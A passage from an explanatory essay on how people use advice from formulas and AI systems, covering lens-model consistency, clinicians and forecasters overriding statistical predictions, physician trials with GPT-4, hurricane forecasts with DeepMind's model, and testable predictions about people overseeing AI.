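These experiments cannot show the average effect of AI advice, because the advice was almost never right. If pA is zero, the accuracy formula reduces to pH·(1−f). The rate of following correct advice no longer matters, and following the AI can only lower accuracy. Taken at face value, the fall from 27.5% to 9.2% implies an f of about two-thirds, meaning that people gave up that share of the answers they would otherwise have got right. In the ten pooled datasets, f was 0.20. In most of those datasets, people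 had answered on their own before seeing the AI's answer, whereas the film participants answered only once, about details that few of them remembered.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that deferring to such an unreliable AI cannot be sensible delegation. Judged by the results, they are right, but participants did not know that the questions had been chosen to make the AI fail. Someone used to accurate answers from language models could reasonably have expected them here too, and several stronger models did often answer all but the hardest question correctly. It remains untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

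## Inconsistent judgment and the cost of more cues

A reviewer who knows that the AI is reliable on history may still accept its verdict on one history answer and reject it on a nearly identical one a week later. This lowers the reviewer's consistency (Rs), which is multiplied by matching and predictability in the lens model equation. If residual agreement is zero, a reviewer with a consistency of 0.80 gets 80% of the accuracy that the same weights would give if applied identically every time. The reviewer also gets only 80% of any gain from better advice or better weights.

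### Replacing people with models of themselves

Researchers can estimate how much inconsistency reduces accuracy by replacing a person with a regression model of that person's judgments, which removes the inconsistency. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg proposed this in 1970 to improve clinical judgments. Robyn Dawes published a case study of graduate admissions in 1971, and Colin Camerer examined the general conditions under which the method works in 1981. Researchers call it *bootstrapping* because it improves the judgments without any outside information.

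In the meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth, these models had an average achievement of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people they described. The models were ahead on average for every type of task and judge in the analysis. The equation shows why this is so common. Inconsistency costs a person G·Re·(1−Rs), while anything useful that the model misses is worth C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²). The person therefore does better than the model only if:

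C > (G·Re / √(1−Re²)) · √((1−Rs)/(1+Rs))

With the average values from the meta-analysis, the right-hand side is 0.35, but the average C is only 0.05. Most people would need to know far more than the listed cues to make up for their inconsistency.

The models outperformed novices by 0.11 on average but experts by only 0.01. With the experts' average values, the threshold falls to 0.23, still above their average C of 0.17. Karelaia and Hogarth also found that the models' lead was larger when the task was more predictable, when the researchers supplied the cues, and when the cues overlapped less.

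The 0.64 comes from the same judgments that researchers used to fit the models, and Karelaia and Hogarth note that only new cases can properly test the models. Armstrong reviewed comparisons between people and models of their judgment in eleven tasks, including financial, educational and personnel decisions. The models were more accurate in eight tasks, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one.

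People can't easily get the same benefit by resolving to stick to their own rule, because they often misdescribe it. *Do You Really Need More Information?*, a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (CIA, 1999), describes an experiment in which stock market analysts predicted the growth of 50 securities and then explained how much weight they had given each factor. In this and similar studies, a regression fitted to people's decisions described those decisions better than their own explanations did. People overstated the influence of minor factors and understated how much they relied on a few major ones.

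### How consistent the advised reviewer must be

The running example has mostly assumed a perfectly consistent reviewer. When the AI's verdict correlates with the documents at 0.8, this reviewer reaches 0.658 by giving the verdict a weight of 0.30. The table shows how this figure and the best achievable ones change as consistency falls.

| Consistency | Documents only | Advice at weight 0.30, ρ = 0.8 | Advice at best weight, ρ = 0.8 | Advice at best weight, ρ = 0.4 |
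|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

At a consistency of 0.80, the average in the meta-analysis, the unaided reviewer reaches 0.48 and the advised reviewer 0.53. This gain shrinks if considering the AI's verdict makes the reviewer less consistent, and it disappears if consistency falls below 0.73.

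Inconsistency alone can also prevent synergy. A reviewer who copies the AI reaches an accuracy of 0.70, however erratic their own judgment is. To match that with their own weighting of the cues, even the best weights require a consistency of about 0.90 when the overlap is only 0.4, and above 0.99 when it is 0.8. Few people in the lens model studies were that consistent.

Advice can also make people more consistent. Suppose all of the reviewer's inconsistency comes from reading the documents, and the reviewer then moves exactly 30% of the way towards the AI's verdict every time. Noise from the first estimate then makes up a smaller share of the final judgment, so consistency rises from 0.80 to 0.89 and achievement reaches 0.59. If the reviewer instead adopts the verdict in a random 30% of cases and ignores it in the rest, achievement is 0.55. This is still well above 0.48, because each final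 judgment is either the reviewer's own or the AI's more accurate one.

Inconsistent trust in the AI therefore can't eliminate augmentation in this example. Augmentation would disappear only if the extra material made the reviewer use the rest of the evidence less reliably.

### Giving the same people more information

The best-known evidence that extra information can have this effect comes from horse racing. In *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, Slovic (1973) argued that people depart from their own policies partly because random error and systematic bias affect their judgments without their noticing. He and his colleagues studied eight expert handicappers, who predict races from charts of past performance. Each expert saw a list of 88 variables, such as the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry, and chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he most wanted. Each expert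 then ranked the top five horses in each of 40 real but disguised races, once with each amount of information, and stated his confidence.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie ran a similar test with college football experts. According to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), the experts saw six performance statistics for each team, without the teams' names, and predicted the winner. They then received six more statistics at a time, up to 30, and predicted again after each addition. The table combines these results with the handicapping figures in *Additional information*, a research summary.

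| Task | Items of information | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of a ten-horse race | 5 | 17% | 19% |
| Winner of a ten-horse race | 10 | 17% | 24% |
| Winner of a ten-horse race | 40 | 17% | Over 30% |
| Winner of a football game | 6 | 63% | 68% |
| Winner of a football game | 30 | 67% | 79% |

With five items, the handicappers' confidence was about right. With 40, they expected to pick nearly twice as many winners as they did. Three of the eight became less accurate with more information, two became more accurate and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. The football experts' accuracy improved by four percentage points, while their confidence rose by eleven.

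Stuart Oskamp had found the same pattern among clinicians in 1965. He gave 32 psychologists the case file of a relatively normal person in four parts, one at a time, each covering a different period of the person's life. After each part, the psychologists answered the same 25 questions about the person's personality, all with known answers. According to the CIA chapter, their confidence rose strongly while their accuracy hardly improved.

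Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) concluded from three studies, reported in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, that people don't allow for the limits on their ability to use additional information. The CIA chapter suggests that details with no real influence on a judgment still raise confidence in it, because the conclusion seems to rest on a lot of data.

Some apparent overconfidence may be a product of noise. If confidence ratings contain random error, some answers will get high ratings by accident and be right less often than those ratings imply. *Confidence in judgment* (Harvey, 1997) discusses this explanation but objects that its supporters seem to use "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists set out to explain. Random error alone also does not explain why the handicappers' average confidence rose as they received more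 information.

Only the handicapping study measures consistency directly, because the experts judged some races twice. In a passage of his talk reproduced in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), Slovic compares the two sets of rankings by how often the first-place horse changed, how many of the five places changed, and how far the horses moved. On all three measures, the experts were considerably inconsistent and became more so with more information.

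If their consistency fell while their accuracy stayed level, the additional variables probably helped somewhat, but the added noise cancelled the benefit. An advised reviewer faces a similar risk. But the evidence comes from eight people, and the share of winners picked is not a correlation, so the lens model equation doesn't apply to it directly.

More information sometimes helps. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, found that people who gathered more information performed better. But they chose how much to gather, so they may also have been more careful in other ways. More information can also reduce overconfidence when people state a range for an unknown quantity, because they may widen the range as their predictions improve.

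The CIA chapter plausibly suggests that more data is likely to help when people already have a sound procedure for combining it. In assessing a military division's readiness for combat, for example, accuracy depends mainly on how complete and accurate the data are. More data may not help when the right way to combine the evidence is in doubt, as in much political analysis. The chapter also cites research in which medical students who stressed thorough data collection over forming and testing hypotheses made less accurate diagnoses than average.

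### More cues mainly affect the weights

Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis covers far more people than the racing and football studies, and it locates the damage in a different place.

| Number of cues | Tasks | Achievement | Matching | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 69 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Three | 90 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| More than three | 97 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Matching averaged 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more, while consistency did not vary with the number of cues. People with more cues therefore applied worse weights, but just as consistently. This counts against a simple overload explanation, in which extra cues make people's judgments erratic.

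Statistical artefacts could explain some of this contrast. A regression with more cues fits more noise, which makes judges look more consistent than they are. Tasks with more than three cues averaged 111 judgments per judge. With that many judgments and ten cues, a true consistency of 0.77 would appear as about 0.79. Leipold and colleagues showed in their work on hierarchical models that fitting noise also makes matching look worse than it is. The regressions could therefore have hidden a small drop in consistency, and the true drop in matching may be smaller than 0.17.

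The meta-analysis and the handicapping study may both be right, because they make different comparisons. Slovic tested the same experts with 5 to 40 items of information, a range that falls entirely within the meta-analysis's top category. The meta-analysis compares different people doing different tasks, and it does not show what happens between, say, six cues and thirty.

An extra cue can lead people to give too little weight to better ones. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) found that people predicted basketball games less accurately when they learned the teams' names as well as their statistics, because they relied less on the statistics. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less but still believed that the names had helped them. Underweighting the statistics is a failure of matching, which can occur without any loss of consistency.

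The way people obtain the cues also matters. In tasks with more than three cues, people who were given the cue values had a consistency of 0.83 and matching of 0.67. People who had to work out the values themselves were less consistent (0.75) but weighted the cues better (matching of 0.80), and their achievement was higher, at 0.62 compared with 0.46. Since an AI's verdict is also given ready-made, the comparison suggests that people may use it consistently but weight it poorly, although the two groups of tasks probably differed in other ways too.

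Consistency does suffer in one kind of task, which Karelaia and Hogarth call *non-compensatory*. In these tasks, each cue deserves more weight than all the less important cues combined. Average consistency was 0.74 in these tasks and 0.82 in others. Adding advice from a strong AI can make a task non-compensatory. In the running example at ρ = 0.8, the best rule gives the AI's verdict 85% of the weight and the documents 15%. If the advised reviewer's consistency fell from 0.80 to 0.74, achievement would be 0.49, barely above the 0.48 available without the AI.

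### Noise and selectivity

A low consistency score (Rs) does not always mean that a person is wavering. The three reviewers in the previous section all had an Rs of 0.84, but the one who followed the AI only on history was using a skill. Forcing that reviewer to give the AI the same weight in every case would have removed that skill.

Repeated cases separate noise from selectivity. Suppose a person judges the same set of cases twice, far enough apart to forget the first answers, and the two sets of judgments correlate at rt. If the random errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the variance of the judgments divides into three shares:

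- Rs² comes from the person's linear rule.
- rt − Rs² comes from stable habits that the linear rule misses.
- 1 − rt is noise.

For a reviewer with a consistency of 0.80 and a repeat correlation of 0.80, the linear rule would therefore account for 64% of the variance in judgments, other stable habits for 16% and noise for 20%. If the repeat correlation were only 0.64, everything outside the linear rule would be noise. The method fails if people remember their first answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are, or if they learn between the two occasions, which makes them look noisier than they are.

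A high repeat correlation shows that a habit is stable, but residual agreement (C) is needed to show whether it is useful, as the three reviewers illustrate.

| When the reviewer follows the AI | Consistency | Repeat correlation | Residual agreement | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on history | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.775 |
| In a random half of cases | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Only on medicine | 0.84 | 1.00 | −0.37 | 0.525 |

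The bias-information-noise model of forecasting works without repeated cases. It compares forecasts with outcomes to separate bias (a general tendency to forecast too high or too low), information (variation in the forecasts that is related to the outcomes) and noise (variation that is unrelated to them).

Bonavita and Geer (2025), in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*, explain a related method for weather models at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They split a forecast's departures from the usual weather into a part that lies along the true departures and a part at right angles to them. The two resulting errors then add up by Pythagoras' theorem:

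total error² = information error² + noise error²

For judgments with the same average and spread as the criterion, the squared information error is (1 − ra)² and the squared noise error is 1 − ra². The squared noise error is 0.40 for the history reviewer, 0.58 for the random reviewer and 0.72 for the medicine reviewer. The medicine reviewer is the noisiest, despite giving exactly the same answers on a second reading, because noise in this framework means any variation unrelated to the truth, including variation from a bad rule applied consistently. Showing a judge the same cases twice measures only the noise that changes from one occasion to the next, which is the part that a model of the judge removes.

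Bonavita and Geer also describe an effect that resembles bootstrapping. Averaging many runs of a weather model lowers the total error, but earlier work by Feng, Toth, Zhang and Peña showed that it does so mainly by reducing noise. The average contained less information than a single standard forecast. A model of a judge can similarly reduce noise but lose information.

To measure noise in people's reliance on an AI, researchers would need to show them the same case with the same advice more than once. Some of the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues did read the same X-rays four times, but with different information each time, so a change in one radiologist's reading could reflect the AI's prediction, the clinical history or ordinary inconsistency. Averages over many readings still give a fair estimate of the AI's effect, but they don't show how consistently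 each radiologist used it.

Without repeated judgments of the same case, noise can look like an inability to tell good advice from bad. In the ten datasets that Berger, Analytis and colleagues pooled, people's discrimination (d′) between correct and incorrect advice was about 0.43. Random variation in how much evidence a person requires before accepting advice lowers this figure. If that requirement varied as much as the evidence itself, an observed d′ of 0.43 would correspond to an underlying d′ of 0.61.

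## Clinicians and forecasters who may override a formula

Clinicians and forecasters had predictions from formulas, which they were free to override, long before anyone could consult a language model. The formula plays the same role as the AI adviser in the running example. The true outcome usually becomes known eventually, so researchers can check whether overriding the formula helped.

### From contest to override

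The better-known research tests the expert against the formula. In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians with statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as whether a parolee would stay out of prison. The formula did at least as well in every study. Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, though nearly half of the studies showed no clear difference. Meehl wrote in a later preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of studies favoured the clinician.

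In these contests the expert works without the formula. An expert who can see the formula's answer could accept it in most cases, correct it in a few, and end up more accurate than either the expert or the formula alone.

Jack Sawyer reviewed 45 studies in 1966, separating how people collect information from how they combine it. In what he called *clinical synthesis*, a clinician sees the formula's prediction along with everything else and then decides. He found that this had no advantage over letting a formula combine all the information, including the clinicians' own observations. Clinicians seemed to contribute most by recording what they noticed in a form that a formula could use.

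In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl described an experiment by Leli and Filskov in which clinicians tried to identify progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence test results. A statistical rule got 83% of new cases right. Using the same data, inexperienced clinicians got 63% right and experienced ones 58%. When clinicians also saw the rule's conclusion, the inexperienced group improved to 68% and the experienced group to 75%, and the improvement seemed to depend on how much they relied on the rule.

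The experienced clinicians gained 17 points from the rule and would have gained another 8 by always following it. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern, augmentation without synergy, with AI decades later. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, so they make more wrong corrections than right ones. They thought clinicians might do better than the formula if they overrode it less often, but nobody had tested this properly.

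### The broken leg

Meehl thought experts should sometimes override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare to appear in the data behind the formula, but anyone can see that its prediction no longer holds.

The override is justified because the fact is indisputable and almost settles the matter by itself. An impression that the professor has seemed tired lately is less certain and much weaker evidence. It may be slightly informative, but if we relied on it, we would also predict an evening at home on many nights when the professor goes out as usual.

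As with AI advice, overriding a formula improves accuracy only if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Suppose a formula answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy p, and an expert overrides a share s of its wrong answers and a share f of its correct ones. Overriding helps only if s/f is greater than p/(1 − p). The ratio must be above 2.3 for a formula that is right 70% of the time, and above 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. The table shows results for an expert who overrides 40% of the formula's wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones.

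| Formula's accuracy | Errors corrected per 100 cases | Correct answers spoiled per 100 cases | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 90% | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| 95% | 2 | 9.5 | −7.5 |

The expert is equally good at spotting mistakes in every row, yet a habit of overriding that helped with an old formula can do harm with a better one. The arithmetic assumes that the better formula's remaining errors are as easy to spot as the old one's, which may not be true. A broken leg passes the test at any realistic level of accuracy, because f is close to zero.

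Most overrides are not based on facts like this. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) describes experiments in which people adjusted statistical forecasts even when they had no additional information, partly because they saw patterns in random variation. In one of these experiments, by Lim and O'Connor (1995), participants kept making adjustments even though a display showed them that doing so was reducing accuracy and costing them money. Other experiments found that adjustments tend to help when they respond to a real event the formula has missed, such as a sales promotion, and the information about it is reliable.

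Almost every case has something unusual about it, so an expert who looks for a reason to override the formula will usually find one. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, retell the story of a Nobel laureate who published a hypothesis to explain an oddity in an economic graph. The oddity later turned out to be an arithmetic error. They also suggest that people who put skill and effort into adjusting forecasts come to believe they can predict random movements, which encourages them to adjust more.

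### Physicians with language models

Physicians can now consult an AI system that often diagnoses written cases better than they do. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave complex written cases to 50 physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

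Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians had written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but they tested none of these explanations. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined chat logs from two randomised trials and sorted physicians by whether they pasted in the whole case, pasted in parts of it, wrote their own summary, or typed short queries as if into a search engine. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores. The physicians chose their own approach, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but it makes one form of poor prompting, giving the model too little information, look less likely as an explanation.

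We also can't tell from the trial how often physicians rejected a correct diagnosis from GPT-4 and how often they never received one. GPT-4 scored 92% when researchers gave it the full case, but the physicians saw only its replies to their own questions.

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a 2025 trial with 70 clinicians that comes closer to a real test. The clinician and a customised GPT system assessed the case independently. The AI then summarised where the two agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. In one version the clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and in the other they gave theirs first.

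| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 available on request | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, clinician's opinion first | 75 | 82 | 90 |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, AI's opinion first | 75 | 85 | 90 |

The second trial shows clear augmentation. The AI alone scored 15 points higher than unaided clinicians, and clinicians who had its help closed 7 to 10 points of that gap. Goh's physicians closed about 2 points of a 16-point gap. The synthesis may explain the difference, but so may the trials' different AI systems, cases and scoring. Neither trial shows synergy. In the second, the assisted clinicians were not significantly less accurate than the AI alone, but a trial of this size could have missed a real five-point gap.

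Other trials have had mixed results. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review, describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2), though part of the gain may have come from the extra two minutes or so they spent on each case. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which a medical language model certified in the European Union saved physicians time on rheumatology cases but did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

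*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2026 radiology experiment in which the model's standard answer raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 points (interval −1.8 to 11.8) and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0). Neither gain was statistically significant. But the format of the advice had a large effect overall, so a null result for one format is weak evidence about language models in general.

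Physicians can also follow the model when they should override it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which gave some of them error-free suggestions and others suggestions with serious, deliberately planted mistakes. About 70% used it, NEJM Clinician reports, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course did not fully protect them from bad advice. But the comparison group received good advice rather than none, so some of the difference may be due to the good advice raising that group's scores.

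In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and three co-authors, including the investor Vinod Khosla, argued from evidence of this kind that when an AI consistently outperforms physicians, it also outperforms physicians working with AI. Their essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised by Medical Economics, adds that people who step in to correct the AI's errors will probably make its results worse. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, answered in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji cites medicine's decades of experience with efforts to improve the quality of care as a reason for caution.

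On accuracy, the essay's claim fits the average result in the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, and no trial in the table contradicts it. But the trials are a poor test of the claim, because they use written cases that contain everything the physician knows about the patient, and the AI can read all of it. The physician can't see the patient wince on standing up, or hear from a relative that he stopped taking his tablets. This format leaves out almost every broken leg, so the trials measure overriding under the worst conditions for the physician.

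That objection has limits as well. In some of the studies in Sawyer's review, clinicians had interviewed people and the formula did not include information from the interviews, yet the clinicians still showed no advantage. Additional information can help people override a formula well only if they recognise which parts of it matter.

### Sales forecasts that managers adjust

Companies that make or sell goods provide much larger samples, and their forecasters often do have information that is not in the formula. Software typically extrapolates a product's past sales with a simple statistical method. Staff from forecasting, marketing, sales and production then meet and adjust the forecast, for example because a promotion is coming up.

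Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four such companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009). Adjustments improved average accuracy in three of them. Larger adjustments tended to produce larger improvements, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction.

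According to the 2006 working paper by Fildes and colleagues, the three manufacturers, which made drugs, food and household products, adjusted about 70% of their forecasts. The table shows the absolute error as a percentage of actual sales, and the means leave out the most extreme 2% of values.

| Manufacturers' adjustments | Number | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
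|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

Downward adjustments cut the mean error by 20.3 points, while upward ones increased it by 10.5. Averaged over all adjustments, the improvement was 3.6 points, the figure Fildes and Goodwin report. They add that banning upward adjustments would have raised the improvement to over 20 points, but this is true only of the forecasts that people would still have adjusted. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts in the table, the improvement would have been about 9 points, still two and a half times what the companies achieved.

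Upward adjustments reduced the median error, so the typical one was not harmful, but a minority of large overestimates raised the mean. Measuring error as a percentage of sales also exaggerates the contrast between upward and downward adjustments. Someone who forecasts 200 units and sells 100 has an error of 100%, but someone who forecasts 100 and sells 200 has an error of 50%. The percentage error from forecasting too high can grow without limit, so this measure weights excessive optimism more heavily than excessive caution.

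Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, a result that doesn't depend on how we measure an adjustment's size. Among the manufacturers, 34% of upward adjustments raised a forecast that was already too high, while 28% of downward ones lowered a forecast that was already too low. An upward adjustment in the wrong direction added 44 points to the error on average. Fildes and colleagues checked whether the forecasters had expected a rise in sales that came a month late. They found little sign of this, because a third of the adjustments in the month after such a mistake were also in the wrong direction. Optimism seems the likelier cause, perhaps encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing.

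Size mattered in both directions. The table divides adjustments at the median size for each company or group of products.

| Share of adjustments in the right direction | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% |

Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that a forecaster who makes a large change has to defend it if things go wrong, and so will usually have solid information about a coming event. A small change may be a hedge based on a rumour, or a way for the forecaster to show that they are still doing their job. This is Meehl's argument in a commercial setting, with the promotion as the broken leg. The explanation remains an inference, because the study used the size of an adjustment as a stand-in for the quality of the information behind it. The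 manufacturers' small upward adjustments were in the right direction 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

The retailer's upward adjustments doubled the mean error from 32% to 65%. Its forecasters were often estimating a level of demand that sales would be unlikely to exceed, so that the shops would not run out of stock, rather than predicting sales. Such an estimate will look inflated when compared with actual sales, even if it is a sensible stock level. Fildes and Goodwin still criticise the practice, because the retailer called these numbers "forecasts" and had never worked out how much risk of running out was acceptable.

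These results are more favourable to human judgment than most of the clinical ones, partly because the formula was weak. The software used only a product's sales history. The companies were close to the case in the top row of the previous table on overrides, where even a moderately selective expert improves on the formula.

### Weather forecasters and better guidance

Weather forecasters can also override a formula, and their formulas have improved over time. At the US Weather Prediction Center, forecasters see the output of several computer models before issuing their own forecasts. In *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) compared the forecasters' predictions with the models' over many years.

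The *threat score* for rain forecasts is the number of correctly predicted events divided by the number of events that either occurred or were forecast. By this measure, the forecasters beat the two main American models by 20–40% over two decades when predicting an inch of rain within a day. They beat the stronger European model by 5–15%, a lead that nearly doubled in five years. People therefore improved on any single model, and may have been learning to add more skill.

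The result changed when Novak and colleagues compared the forecasters with stronger automatic forecasts. An automatic system at the centre averaged many models and corrected their usual biases, and in 2012 its rain forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the forecasters'. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, a bias-corrected average of many runs of the European model was significantly better than the forecasters. The automatic rain forecast came out only about an hour before the official one, so the forecasters had little time to build on it. The comparison therefore does not show how well they could have done if they had started from the best guidance.

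Forecasters improved on the formula most when they made large changes to its predictions. Novak and colleagues compared forecasters' temperature predictions with those from a standard statistical correction of the main American model. When forecasters made small changes to the corrected predictions, they reduced the error by about 5%. They rarely made changes of at least 8°F (4.4°C), but when they did, they usually moved the prediction in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. Forecasters also beat the American and European models at predicting three inches of rain within the coming day, though they didn't beat the automatic system, and their advantage had gone by the third day ahead.

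Temperature forecasts show the same pattern as sales forecasts, even though the two groups of experts had very different training. In both cases, forecasters probably make large changes when they have noticed a specific failure of the formula. Novak and colleagues give examples such as a model that predicts a tropical storm that doesn't exist. However, they compared large changes with only one fairly weak formula, and they call for the same test against the best available guidance.

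### Hurricane forecasts in the age of AI

The US National Hurricane Center now faces a version of that test. Every six hours, its forecasters predict each storm's position and wind strength up to five days ahead. In 2025 they used AI models in live operations for the first time, including one from Google DeepMind. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the official forecasts with "early" versions of the models, which are available in time for forecasters to use. When a model's newest run would arrive too late, the early version is the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

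The table gives the average distance, in nautical miles, between the predicted and actual positions of storms in 2025.

| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

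Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's lead over the official forecast in the Atlantic as slight, but its errors were 15–18% smaller between one and three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific, the lead appeared at longer forecast ranges and reached 27% at four days. The official forecast had a noticeable advantage only at five days in the Atlantic, and that comparison is based on 59 forecasts. The figures exclude the first storms of the season because the model was not yet available.

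Forecasters did better at predicting the strength of storms. In the eastern Pacific, their wind speed errors were smaller than DeepMind's at every lead time, and in the Atlantic the two were close. In the 2023 to 2025 seasons, the official forecasts also identified rapid strengthening better than the real-time models in the comparison. This human skill is encouraging because rapid strengthening is dangerous and fairly uncommon.

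DeepMind's lead on storm tracks has continued. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports results up to September 6, 2026 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. The two did equally well on storm strength. A system that weights several models by past performance and corrects their biases did better than both.

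The official track forecasts, made by forecasters who can consult DeepMind's, are therefore an example of advice without synergy. The data can't show whether there is augmentation, because nobody knows how accurate the same forecasters would have been without the model. Their track forecasts for the eastern Pacific set accuracy records in 2025, but the storms there were somewhat easier to predict than usual, and the forecasters could use other models too. A randomised comparison of forecasters with and without the AI would show whether it makes them more accurate.

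Some of the shortfall is deliberate, because an official forecast has to be steady as well as accurate. Officials use it to decide on evacuations, which are expensive and slow to reverse. The Hurricane Center issues watches about 48 hours before dangerous winds or a storm surge are expected, and warnings about 36 hours before. If the predicted landfall swung back and forth every six hours, people would not know when to act. Forecasters call steadiness from one forecast to the next *continuity*, which is different from consistency in the lens model. When a model's prediction shifts, they tend to move their forecast only part of the way and wait to see whether the next run confirms the change.

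In judge-adviser terms, this is a low weight of advice. It makes the forecast less accurate whenever the shift turns out to be real, but can make it more accurate when the shift is just noise in the model. Lowry writes that the Hurricane Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for continuity. The published errors don't separate the accuracy lost this way from the accuracy lost by misjudging the guidance, so a 30% gap doesn't mean that forecasters misread the model by that much.

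Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the westernmost islands of Hawaii in September 2026, illustrates the trade-off between a small average error and a steady forecast. Its expected track moved well to the east during the last three days before its closest approach, which suddenly put those islands at risk of a direct hit. DeepMind had the smallest average track error of any forecast, but its early predictions jumped about, while the official track moved east in small steps. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center who compiled the 2026 figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the correct track sooner and had been steadier about the timing. That could have been worth more than a smaller average error to an official deciding when to warn the islands.

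## What this research predicts for people overseeing AI

Hurricane forecasters find out within days where a storm went, while someone who reviews an AI's code or research may never learn whether it was sound. Findings about forecasters and clinicians may therefore not carry over to people overseeing AI, but they lead to predictions that experiments could refute.

### Five predictions

In the table, "the AI" is the system giving the advice. In oversight, this can be the model under review or a separate assistant.

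| Prediction | Component it rests on | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance raises accuracy mostly where the AI is already right | Residual agreement (C), because people can barely tell good advice from bad | Assisted people catch more of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its correct answers |
| Help from the model under review, or a similar one, adds little | Predictability (Re), because the help repeats existing evidence | Such help exposes the model's errors as well as equally accurate help from an unrelated source |
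| Confidence rises more than accuracy | Conditional bias in the skill score | Confidence rises only as much as accuracy does |
| When the AI is stronger than the person, free override loses to a fixed rule | Matching (G) and consistency (Rs), with C too small to compensate | People who override freely beat a rule fitted on other cases |
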